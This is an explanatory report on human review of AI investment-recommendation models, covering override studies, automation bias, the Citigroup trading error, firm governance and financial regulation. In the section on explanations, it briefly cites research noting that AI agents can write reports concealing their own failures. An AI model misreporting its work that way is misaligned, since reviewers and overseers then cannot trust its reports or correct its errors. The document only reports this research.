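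The study also offers some evidence that a machine's help improves people's decisions. When vendors began selling data such as satellite images of shop car parks, analysts who covered the affected companies improved relative to the AI analyst. Most of the improvement was at brokers that had hired AI specialists. This shows that machine-processed data made the analysts better, but not that they would beat a model with the same data.

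### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

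Whether combining a person with an AI helped depended largely on which performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, as a portfolio manager does with an AI that recommends investments.

In one group of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People spotting fake reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

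These results suggest that if a share-picking model is better than the manager, letting her override it freely will cost money. But the experiments tested people such as doctors, students and online workers, and a task like identifying the bird in a photograph has a right answer. A share's monthly return is mostly noise, so a manager has less chance to learn when her own judgement is better than the model's.

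*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure relies on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

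In the 2026 review, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. At a fund, the model could rank the shares while the manager looks for facts outside the model's data, instead of both judging how attractive each share is. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

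### What fund returns add

Systematic funds follow rules with little daily human intervention, while discretionary funds rely on a manager's judgement. In *Man vs. Machine* (2017), Harvey, Rattray and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge fund using returns from 1996 to 2014. The two kinds performed similarly after adjusting for volatility and common risk factors. Several of the researchers worked for Man Group, which sells systematic funds, and the data predates the use of deep learning in most funds. ESMA's more recent comparison of AI funds with other EU equity funds also found no significant difference in performance.

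A fund's label is also a poor guide to how closely its manager follows a model. *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (Hu, Rohrer and Zhang, 2026) instead measures how closely US equity funds' trades match the signals of a deep neural network. A close match doesn't show that a manager used such a network, because a manager can make the same trades without one.

In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) examined how much of a manager's trading is routine. They trained an LSTM on the holdings of 1,706 actively managed US equity funds between 1990 and 2023. For each share a fund held, the model predicted whether the manager would buy more, sell some or make no real change in the next quarter. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the manager's most common action.

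Managers' positions that the LSTM predicted incorrectly returned 7.98% a year, compared with 7.07% for those it predicted correctly. The fifth of managers who were hardest to predict beat similar funds by 0.36% over the next four quarters, while the easiest to predict trailed by 0.42%. Managers with more of their own money in the fund were harder to predict, and those who ran many funds were easier.

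Reuter (2025), in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, was not convinced that unpredictable trades show skill or effort. Deposits and withdrawals by a fund's investors, for example, can affect both its trading pattern and its returns. He also noted that predicting whether a manager will buy is easier than predicting how much and when. He had asked ChatGPT to critique *Mimicking Finance* too, and one issue in its critique was how much of the 71% came from correctly predicting that a manager would do nothing.

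The LSTM imitated managers rather than recommending shares, so the study doesn't show that overriding a recommender helps. It does suggest a way to check overrides. If a simple program can predict a manager's vetoes, perhaps because she rejects every company worth less than €1 billion, the firm can turn that habit into a rule, test it on past data, and free her to spend more time on decisions that no rule captures.

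### Why managers reject good ideas

One cause of harmful overrides is what psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether to tie a bonus to their own forecasts or an algorithm's. People who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

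A share-picking model gives managers many chances to react this way. If 53.5% of a useful model's top picks beat the average share, as calculated earlier, and the picks are independent, a manager who buys ten of them has a 29% chance of seeing six or more trail the average. She may then reject the next ten, although nothing is wrong with the model. Managers can also accept a model's advice too readily, but they then make few overrides to measure.

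The same researchers found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and that their forecasts improved as a result. A fund could let its manager change each position by up to a fifth without giving a reason, but require a written reason for a veto. These experiments did not test whether that works with professional investors.

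### When an override is justified

Managers have the strongest case for overriding the model when they know a relevant fact that it lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula may predict well whether a professor will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

Suppose that a competitor sues Tarn Pumps, the company in the earlier example, over the patent on its main product. The model uses prices and accounts but no court filings. The fund plans to buy €6 million of shares, with an expected gain of €18,000 in the first month after trading costs. If the lawsuit adds a 10% chance that the shares will fall by 25% during that month, it adds an expected loss of €150,000, so the manager should veto the purchase.

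The veto can be right even if other investors already know about the lawsuit. Their selling may have made Tarn look cheap compared with last year's profit, which could be why the model ranked it so high. The low price would then reflect a real risk. Tarn would be expected to return about as much as the average share, and the fund would lose about €54,000 in trading costs by buying it.

The expected gain is so small that an extra 1.2% chance of a 25% fall would cancel it. A nervous manager could imagine a risk of that size for every company on the list, and if she rejected them all, the fund would get nothing from the model. To reject a company, she therefore needs a specific fact rather than a general worry, and she should check that the model lacked it. If the model's inputs include news, its forecast may already reflect the lawsuit.

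The analyst study suggests that such facts are most common at the kinds of companies where human analysts were more likely to beat the AI: companies in financial distress, small companies whose shares trade thinly, and those with many intangible assets, such as patents and research. The AI did best where there was a lot of public information to process. A veto of a struggling drug developer therefore deserves more trust than a veto of a large supermarket chain that publishes detailed figures every quarter.

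### Funds in which the model decides alone

The Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF (AIEQ) has traded since October 2017. It tracks an index of US shares that a model running on IBM's Watson platform selects and updates monthly. Its issuer, Amplify ETFs, reports that the fund returned 6.58% over the year to the end of October 2026, while the index returned 7.35%. The gap is about equal to the 0.75% annual fee, as one would expect if nobody overrides the model's picks.

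The fund gained 9.4% a year from its launch, but only 3.1% a year over the last five years. At its worst in those five years, it was 38.85% below its previous peak, according to ETF Central's *Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF*. Amplify's performance table compares the fund only with the AI-selected index, so it doesn't show whether the model's picks did better than a cheap fund tracking the whole market.

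HIAI, a fund that Ai Funds launched for its BAILA agent to run, has almost no track record. It began trading on 21 August 2026, according to a notice from the exchange operator Cboe (2026). Each week BAILA selects shares from the 1,000 most liquid in the United States, and it can move money into cash-like funds when risk rises. It also sets the size of each position, according to ETF Central's *ETF News You Missed This Week* (2026).

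Pensions & Investments' *HIAI*, a fact sheet dated 25 August, shows a three-day return of −0.32% and assets of $510,000. At that size, the 0.87% fee would bring in about $4,400 a year, so the fund will have to grow considerably to last long enough to build a useful record. TNW's *FINQ launches two AI-managed ETFs on NYSE Arca* (2026), a contributed article whose claims TNW has not verified, describes two more new funds of this kind.

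Even AIEQ's nine-year record is a short test of whether a model adds value. If a fund's yearly return typically differs from the market's by 8 percentage points, detecting a model's 2-point yearly gain at two standard errors would take 64 years. A long record would still not show whether human overrides help, because that requires comparing the same model's results with and without them.

### Measuring overrides with a shadow portfolio

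A firm can make that comparison itself if it keeps updating the shadow portfolio from paper trading after the fund starts to use the model. The value of the manager's overrides is

V = R − S

where R is the fund's return and S is the shadow portfolio's, both after trading costs. The shadow portfolio doesn't really trade, so the firm has to estimate its costs. It should also use prices from the time when the manager could have acted, and leave out any idea that the mandate forbids, since she had no choice about those.

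The firm can then change the shadow portfolio into the real one step by step. Suppose the rule buys equal amounts of four shares, A to D. Over the next month they return 4%, 2%, −3% and 1% relative to the index. The manager vetoes C and adds her own pick, E, which returns −1%. She puts 10% of the money in A, 30% in B, 50% in D and 10% in E.

| Portfolio | Return relative to index | Effect of the step |
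|---|---|---|
| Shadow portfolio: A, B, C, D in equal amounts | 1.00% | |
| After the veto: A, B, D in equal amounts | 2.33% | +1.33 points |
| After her selection: A, B, D, E in equal amounts | 1.50% | −0.83 points |
| After sizing: the real portfolio | 1.40% | −0.10 points |

Her overrides added 0.40 points in total, all from the veto. If that pattern lasted for years, the firm could keep her vetoes and limit her freedom to add shares or change sizes. How the total is divided among these three kinds of override depends partly on the order of the steps, so the firm should fix the order in advance.

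The firm should also track each rejected idea separately and record the manager's reason for rejecting it. This is easy for listed shares, but a private company or an office block that the fund rejects may have no new price for years. Proposals that the manager never read should go in their own group, because their results reflect her lack of time rather than her judgement.

Hit rates can mislead for vetoes just as they can for the model's picks. Suppose that of 100 rejected ideas, 55 go on to beat the index by 2%, 43 trail it by 2%, and two companies collapse and trail it by 40%. Most of the vetoes were wrong, but the rejected ideas trailed the index by 0.56% on average, so rejecting them was better than buying them all in equal amounts. A manager can therefore add value by avoiding a few large losses, even if most of the ideas she rejects beat the index.

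### How many ideas the firm needs

Suppose that the ideas a manager accepts have a hit rate 2 percentage points higher than those she rejects. With n ideas in each group and hit rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

For a 2-point difference to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.01, which requires about 5,000 accepted and 5,000 rejected ideas. A manager who receives 100 proposals a year would need a century to collect them. A firm with ten such managers would need ten years, and it would probably replace the model and some of the managers in that time.

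A firm usually needs more than 5,000 ideas in each group. With 5,000, the measured gap would fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance, even if the true gap is 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the firm would need almost 10,000 in each group. It needs more ideas in total when the groups are unequal. If the manager rejects only one idea in ten, the firm needs about 28,000 ideas, instead of 10,000, to reach even the two-standard-error level. Repeated proposals of the same share add little information because their outcomes overlap.

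Comparing average returns uses more information than comparing hit rates. If monthly returns are normally distributed and typically differ from the average by 10%, a 2-point gap in hit rate corresponds to about 0.5 percentage points of return a month. About 3,200 ideas in each group would then be enough, though extreme returns in real markets reduce that advantage.

Large effects can be detected much sooner. Detecting a 10-point gap in hit rate takes only 200 accepted and 200 rejected proposals, or four years of data for a manager who receives 100 a year and rejects half. A firm can therefore identify a manager whose overrides are very harmful or very good, but for most managers it will have to set limits on overrides before it has enough records to tell whether they help.

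## Why human review misses bad recommendations

Limits on overrides keep a manager from overruling a good model, but she also has to stop bad recommendations. McGee (2024) notes in *Approaching Emergent Risks*, a study of risk management at UK financial firms, that researchers on AI risk consider this human check fundamental. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down the abilities people need to check it. Their position paper includes no new experiment, but it draws on decades of research into automation. Few of the experiments below tested professional investors, so they are better evidence of how review fails than of how often it fails at a fund.

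### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It often develops because the machine has been reliable. If the model's data was correct for the last 200 ideas, checking the next one against the annual report feels like wasted effort, and skipping the check usually has no consequence.

Share prices do little to correct the habit. If a fund buys a share because of an accounting error and the share then falls, the loss looks like one of the ordinary failures of a useful model, which made up 46 or 47 of every 100 top picks in the earlier calculation. If the share rises, nobody looks for the error.

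In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review their own experiments on people who receive AI recommendations. In one, participants relied on the AI too much, and more so the longer they used it. This also happened when the sessions were short and spread over a longer period, which makes fatigue a less likely explanation. In two other experiments, people often judged well when to trust the AI in easy decisions but relied on it far too much in difficult ones. Zhang and Reicherts explain that someone who is very unsure of the answer has little basis for questioning the recommendation. Their review doesn't report the size of these effects.

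Human analysts were more likely to beat the AI on some companies, such as small or distressed ones. These companies are also hard to value, so a reviewer may be most likely to defer to the model on the ones where her own knowledge could help most.

### Anchoring on the score

Anchoring means starting from a number seen earlier and adjusting it too little. An analyst who would have valued Tarn Pumps at €36 a share might say €42 after seeing that the model ranks it above 99% of other companies. If the shares trade at €40, the analyst would then buy a stock they would otherwise have rejected. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI more often if they see its decision before forming their own.

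*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a recommendation changes a choice people have already made. The subjects were 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who choose their own workplace pension investments. A survey company recruited them as pension savers, not as investment professionals.

Each participant divided a hypothetical pension among 11 products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility. A simulation of the chosen portfolio determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won. Participants then saw one of two AI-proposed portfolios, assigned at random, and could revise their own. The aggressive portfolio, from GPT-4 Turbo, put 30% in the two riskiest products and 20% in the two safest. The conservative one, from GPT-4o, put 10% in the two riskiest and 40% in the two safest.

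People who saw the aggressive proposal ended up with 8 percentage points more in the riskiest products than people who saw the conservative one. About 37% of the difference between the two proposals carried over into the final portfolios (95% interval 30% to 43%). Most participants (81%) revised their choice, and 95% of those moved towards the advice, on average about halfway.

Everyone had the same information about the products, so part of the risk they took depended on which proposal they happened to receive. Each model's advice also varied from one query to the next. The researchers queried each model 100 times and used its most common portfolio, which appeared 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o.

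Moving partway towards a second opinion can be sensible, however, and neither proposal contained a planted mistake. The experiment also can't isolate anchoring, because no group saw the advice before choosing. It does suggest that self-confidence is a poor way to screen advice. Asked afterwards, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for 3%.

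### An assistant that recommends and one that comments

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) comes closer to comparing early advice with late advice. Its 21 participants revised a portfolio of exchange-traded funds (ETFs) for a fictional, rather cautious 40-year-old. Eighteen had experience investing in ETFs, and the other three understood investing. The researchers recruited them mainly through their own networks and chose them for this knowledge, not for working at a fund.

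Each participant used two assistants based on GPT-4o, in random order. RecommendAI proposed ETFs to add or remove. With ExtendAI, participants first wrote a plan, and the assistant then inserted comments into it, for example about overlaps between two holdings.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the decision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| ETFs examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
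| Participants confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Participants satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |

Participants using RecommendAI took 45% of their trades directly from its suggestions, and one admitted to following them "without thinking too much about it". ExtendAI commented on participants' own plans, and 23% of the trades made with it differed from the original plan, which shows that its comments had some influence too.

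The satisfaction figures can't show which assistant led to better investments, because the sample is small, the researchers ran no significance tests, and they invented the later prices. Diversification across countries improved slightly more with ExtendAI, and across industries slightly more with RecommendAI. Participants examined fewer options with RecommendAI yet felt surer of their decisions, which is worrying for a fund.

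### Too little time for each idea

Suppose a reviewer receives 120 ideas in an eight-hour day, which leaves four minutes for each if she takes no breaks. If 3% of the ideas contain a serious error and she catches half of them, she misses 1.8 errors a day, or about 450 in a 250-day year. The 50% catch rate is an assumption, but even a reviewer who caught 89% of the errors would miss about 100 a year.

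In four minutes she can compare the score with a few ratios, but she can't look for something like Tarn's factory sale. She therefore relies on quick checks, such as whether the figures look plausible, which a convincing error will pass. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same behaviour among experienced software developers, who assume an AI agent's code is correct if it passes its automated tests.

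A more accurate model helps less than one might expect, because people who rarely need to intervene tend to stop paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue" when it comes from clicking through repeated requests for permission. If only 1.5% of the ideas contain an error, the reviewer meets one about every four and a half hours. With the same catch rate, 225 errors a year would pass. If the reviewer became less attentive and caught only a quarter of the errors, about 340 would pass.

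Professionals know they can't check everything. Zhang and Reicherts interviewed airline pilots about AI in the cockpit. The pilots said they wouldn't trust it blindly, but they also didn't want to review every recommendation, because that would add work when they were already busy. A portfolio manager with 120 proposals to review has much the same problem, although she can usually postpone a purchase for longer than a pilot can postpone a landing.

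### The Citigroup trading error of May 2022

Warnings are supposed to direct a busy person's attention to the few cases that need it. At Citigroup's London trading business, warnings failed to stop an order thousands of times too large. A person made this error without a model's recommendation, but the case shows in detail how warnings fail.

The fullest account is in the 2024 *Final Notice* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order for 58 million units of a share index, worth $444 billion.

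The trader checked the order but looked only at a field that normally shows the order's value. Because a data feed had failed, the software multiplied the quantity by a price of −1, and the field showed −58 million. Apart from the sign, that was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, adds that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader dismissed the rest, which were soft warnings, without scrolling down. The warning about the size of the whole order was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, showed only that the value could not be found.

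The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A final confirmation box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, which was roughly 3,400 times what the trader had intended. The trader clicked "OK", and an algorithm began selling the shares in small pieces.

The teams monitoring the market also failed to catch the mistake in time. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders but escalated none. It was busy calling other desks and searching the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the order.

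By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. The bank lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls since 2018, and the bank's own auditors had also found weaknesses.

The most important missing control was a hard limit on the value of the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The same limit in London would have cancelled the order before any shares were sold. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the error.

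A fund can avoid several of these faults by designing its review screen to show the most serious warning first, require a separate response to it, and block an order when the data behind a check is missing. A hard limit on order size can also stop a mistaken order for €60 million of Tarn shares instead of €6 million. Reviewers' limited time is better spent on errors the limit can't catch, such as a €6 million order for the wrong company.

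### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation is useful to a reviewer only if it helps her tell sound ideas from flawed ones. Suppose she accepts 80% of sound ideas and 50% of flawed ones when she sees only the score, and 90% and 60% when she also sees a written explanation. She accepts more of both, but the gap is still 30 percentage points, so she is no better at telling them apart.

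Choi and colleagues gave half of their participants a short paragraph on how the AI's portfolio balanced stability and return. About 32% of the difference between the two proposals carried over without the paragraph and 41% with it. This gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.179), and the p-value implies a 95% interval from about −4 to +22 percentage points, so the paragraph may have had no effect or a large one. Since neither proposal was flawed, the experiment also couldn't test whether an explanation helps people spot a bad recommendation.

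Language models make the problem worse because their memos read just as smoothly when a figure, such as Tarn's profit, is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They also note that agents can write reports that conceal their own failures.

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, one participant described slipping into skim-reading with RecommendAI, reading a headline and drawing a conclusion from it. Another tried to check every point and found that the recommendations added work. Both reactions suggest that longer explanations are not necessarily better. If the memo gives Tarn's price as 16 times earnings, a link to the profit statement is more useful than another paragraph of argument, because the analyst can follow the link and find the factory sale.

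### Lost skills and untrained juniors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. A portfolio manager who has not valued a company herself for five years may no longer notice that a forecast of 30% profit growth is absurd for a maker of industrial pumps.

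Mitchell and colleagues report that even experts rely too heavily on AI, especially when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. At a fund, the equivalent might be a specialist in banks who reviews a recommendation about an insurer.

Junior staff may never learn to check AI recommendations. AI is taking over roughly the tasks on which they used to learn to think, while increasing the need for people who can check its work. Morningstar, which interviewed fund managers and researchers between January and April 2026, calls this "the oversight trap". The Spanish fund manager Magallanes said the benefit of ChatGPT was like having several junior analysts available around the clock. A firm that hires fewer juniors for that reason saves money now but may lack competent reviewers in ten years.

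There is little direct evidence that using AI erodes skills in finance. Morningstar reports a concern about this, but no measured decline in anyone's ability. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skills in other fields, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing essays is very different from analyzing companies. Skill loss is still plausible enough for a firm to have junior staff value some companies without AI, since this takes little effort.

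Poor review can also make the model worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that weak oversight may reinforce itself because developers often train AI on human feedback. This could happen with the staff ratings that EQT's researchers used.

### Blame without the power to refuse

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users. Developers and employers tell them to check the output but rarely give them the means to do it. If a firm sends one person 120 ideas a day and holds her responsible for each, it can blame her for the bad ones, but she has little time to review any of them.

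A reviewer may be unable to reject a recommendation in practice, even if the rules allow it. Approval may take one click, while a rejection requires a memo and a meeting with the team that built the model. If she approves a share that falls, she can point to the model's score, but if she rejects one that rises, the mistake is hers alone. Approving is therefore safer for her career, whatever she thinks of the investment.

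This argument is based on incentives, and the experimental support for it is indirect. Zhang and Reicherts, who also worked on the ETF study, report that participants tended to blame RecommendAI for disappointing results, whereas with ExtendAI they seemed to feel that the decision was their own. A harsher example is the Zillow analyst who said he couldn't lower the final prices, even though the firm rated him partly on his valuations.

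The PRA described a trader's typing error as the immediate cause of the Citigroup incident but penalised the firm for its controls. A fund can check its own records for signs of weak controls before anything goes wrong. If 3% of ideas contain an error and a reviewer catches half of those, she should reject about 15 of every 1,000 ideas for that reason alone. If she has rejected none, either she isn't checking the ideas or she isn't free to reject them.

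### Remedies for the reviewer

Cutting the daily list from 120 ideas to 30 would give the reviewer 16 minutes for each. With the same 3% error rate and 50% catch rate, about 112 errors a year would pass instead of 450. If the extra time raised her catch rate to 80%, 45 would pass. The fund would also lose good ideas, but fewer than the cut suggests, because many ideas further down the list would not cover their trading costs. More time alone may not help with the hardest companies, where people rely on the AI because they lack knowledge.

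The analyst could record his own valuation of Tarn before seeing the model's. The ETF study suggests that this makes people look at more of the evidence. It doesn't make their judgment independent of the advice, since Choi and colleagues' participants all decided first and most still moved towards it.

Deciding first can also make people stubborn. Some participants who had worked out a detailed plan dismissed ExtendAI's comments, and one admitted to looking for sentences that confirmed the plan. Zhang and Reicherts therefore suggest giving advice while a person's view is still forming. At a fund, an analyst who knows that he receives only the companies the model ranks highest has also, in effect, already seen the score. To avoid this, the firm could mix in some lower-ranked companies without labelling them.

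**Written reasons for acceptance.** ExtendAI's users spent an average of 8.4 minutes writing their plans, or roughly 1.6 minutes for each of their five or so trades. That is 40% of a four-minute review. Some found that writing made them think, while others found it tedious or struggled to put their strategy into words. In another experiment that Zhang and Reicherts describe, a chatbot asked experienced stock investors probing questions about a stock they intended to buy, which led them to consider points they had neglected. A specific question, such as which part of last year's profit will not recur, will therefore probably work better than an empty box marked "reasons". A reviewer with 120 such boxes to fill in may also resort to copying text.

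**Help during the analysis.** Zhang and Reicherts tested an AI that helped pilots choose an alternative airport by continuously highlighting possible problems in a table of airports, instead of only recommending one. Pilots relied on it less blindly and took about as long to decide. When they got both the highlights and a recommendation, they decided faster. The equivalent for Tarn would be to mark the €10 million from the factory sale while the analyst is still studying the accounts. The pilots were professionals, but the right answer becomes clear much sooner in their field than in investing.

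Planting errors among the recommendations would let the firm measure how often its reviewer catches them. It could add two flawed ideas a day, such as one with a wrong ticker and one with an inflated profit, and have software delete any that she approves before they can become orders. After 50 working days it would have 100 results, enough to estimate her catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. The flaws must vary and resemble real ones, or she will learn to spot only the planted ones. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but none of these studies tested that.

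The firm can then test the other remedies, such as shortening the list. If it plants 100 errors before the change and 100 after, a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 65% is a difference of about two standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. This is far quicker than judging the reviewer by the returns on her decisions, because the firm knows exactly which ideas contain planted errors.

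## Who is accountable inside the firm and what regulators require

A firm can test a reviewer by planting errors and find that she misses half of the bad recommendations, but she can't fix the model or reduce how many recommendations she has to review. Other people in the firm make those decisions, and regulators hold the firm and some of its managers responsible for them.

Many of the terms for these roles come from banking. In 2011 US regulators published guidance, known as SR 11-7, for banks on the risk of errors in models, and many asset managers adopted it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance isn't law and is written for banks, but it describes most of the roles below.

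### The people who oversee the model

Every model needs a named owner, often the head of the team that built it. The owner writes down what the model is for and should notice when a fund uses it for something else, such as ranking small Asian companies with a model trained on large US ones. The owner needs to see how each fund uses the model and have the authority to withdraw it, but doesn't have to be independent. If the portfolio manager owns the model, someone else should also be able to suspend it, because her pay may depend on the returns it produces.

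An inventory lists every model in use, with its version, owner, data sources and the funds that rely on it. It should reveal models that nobody looks after, such as an old version that still feeds one fund after its developer has left. It also shows what the models have in common, such as a data source. If a data vendor reports that its profit figures for Italian companies have been wrong since March, a firm with a good inventory can find the affected funds within an hour instead of asking every team. Somebody outside the research teams should keep the inventory and compare it with server logs and vendor invoices, because a team that forgot to register a model won't report the omission.

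Independent validators check a model they did not build for mistakes that its developers overlooked or had a reason to ignore, such as look-ahead bias in a profitable backtest. The Federal Reserve divides the work into conceptual soundness (whether the design and data make sense), outcomes analysis (whether predictions matched results) and monitoring after release. For a model that recommends investments, validators could rebuild the rankings for ten past dates from the raw data, compare the model with a simple formula, and then track its information coefficient every month. They need the code, the data and the log of abandoned trials.

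Firms also need what bank regulators call "effective challenge", which requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the firm to force a change. A validator who finds a serious error but can only send the developer a memo doesn't have that standing. The 2026 guidance gives more weight to the rigour of validation than to the firm's reporting structure, which suits small firms. A firm of ten people can't staff a validation department, but it can hire an outside specialist whose fee doesn't depend on approving the model. Validation normally comes before first use. If the firm can't wait, it can restrict the model to a small part of the fund until the validators finish.

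**Change control.** Validation covers only the model as it was when checked, so later changes need their own checks. Suppose monthly retraining normally replaces about 8 of the model's top 50 shares, but a developer's correction to one formula replaces 31. The firm should find out whether the old list or the new one is wrong before releasing the correction.

The developer should be able to read the live system but not alter it. A second person reviews each change, compares the rankings before and after, and releases it. The firm keeps the previous version in case it has to revert. Parameters stored in a database or spreadsheet need the same protection as code, because changing one number can reorder the whole ranking. For routine retraining, the firm can approve the procedure once and then review only the results that fall outside an agreed range.

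**Risk and compliance.** The risk team should check individual trades and also watch for several models making the same bet. It needs its own data and should report to someone other than the head of investments. Compliance staff compare what the firm does with what it has told clients. If the firm has promised in a prospectus that a portfolio manager approves every trade, they should check the approval log, where fifty approvals within one second would suggest that the promise is false. Most compliance officers cannot read model code, so they need technical help from someone who does not work for the model's owner.

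Internal auditors check whether the owner, validators and developers followed the firm's procedures; they don't validate the model again. To test change control, they should start from the live system's own log and look for an approval of each change, because a list of approvals would omit the changes that nobody approved. They also need a large enough sample. If one change in twenty lacked approval, a sample of ten would include such a change only 40% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 95% of the time. Auditors need access to every system and should report to the board.

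The board decides how far the firm may rely on models, although directors can't check the code. They should catch problems that each department sees only in part. For example, six portfolio managers might each use the same model within their own limits, so that one error would affect 40% of the firm's assets. The board also has to act when a profitable team refuses to fix a known fault. It can do so only if validators and auditors report to it directly, without the head of investments editing their findings.

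### Which rules bind an asset manager

Most binding rules predate modern AI and apply whether a person, a spreadsheet or a neural network picked the investment. Most texts written specifically about AI are guidance, which a regulator may use in an inspection but does not itself create a legal duty.

| Rules | Status | Do they cover an asset manager's recommender? |
|---|---|---|
| US fiduciary duty and compliance rule | Law | Yes |
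| EU fund and investment-services law | Law | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, from December 2027 | Not for ranking investments |
| UK senior managers regime | Law | Yes, through the responsible manager |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Guidance, from October 2027 | Yes |
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | Guidance | Yes |
| US SR 26-2 | Guidance | No, unless a bank runs it |

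**United States.** The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes investment advisers fiduciaries, so they must act in their clients' best interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) divides this obligation into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Under the duty of care, an adviser must investigate an investment well enough to avoid basing its advice on materially wrong or incomplete information. Under the duty of loyalty, it must disclose conflicts of interest, such as a model that favours shares the firm owns.

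The SEC's compliance rule requires registered advisers to adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, review them at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer. A firm can break this rule even if no client loses money, for instance by having no procedure to deal with a known weakness in its model controls. The SEC has enforced these general duties against advisers over model errors. It proposed specific rules on conflicts of interest in predictive technology in 2023 but withdrew them in June 2025.

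**European Union.** The UCITS Directive governs managers of the main class of retail funds, and the Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive governs managers of hedge, private-equity and property funds. Both require managers to act with due skill and care in the interests of the fund's investors. The detailed rules require them to select investments with a high level of diligence and to have adequate knowledge and understanding of what the fund owns. A high conviction score therefore doesn't justify buying a company that nobody at the firm understands. Managers must also separate risk management from portfolio management, although small UCITS managers have some leeway.

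A third directive, MiFID II, covers firms that manage portfolios for individual clients and requires them to check that their decisions suit each client. It has stricter rules for algorithmic trading, where a computer sets details of an order, such as its timing or price, with little or no human involvement. A system that only recommends investments to a portfolio manager normally falls outside those stricter rules, but connecting it directly to the market could bring it within them.

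ESMA applied MiFID II to AI in a public statement in May 2024. It told firms serving retail clients that their management bodies remain responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement adds no new duties. It doesn't directly address fund managers under the other two directives, but those managers' duties of care lead to much the same result.

The EU AI Act does not classify a system as high-risk just because it recommends investments. *From Principles To Practice* (2026), a survey of the rules by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, identifies two main high-risk uses in finance: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Ranking shares, companies or buildings is neither of these, and it doesn't appear elsewhere in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

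The same firm could still run a high-risk system, for example if one of its funds buys consumer loans and uses AI to score the borrowers. Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, which could include AI that rates portfolio managers' overrides. The duties for these systems, including logging, technical documentation and human oversight, apply from 2 December 2027. The Act's requirements on staff knowledge of AI already apply, including to firms that use only recommenders.

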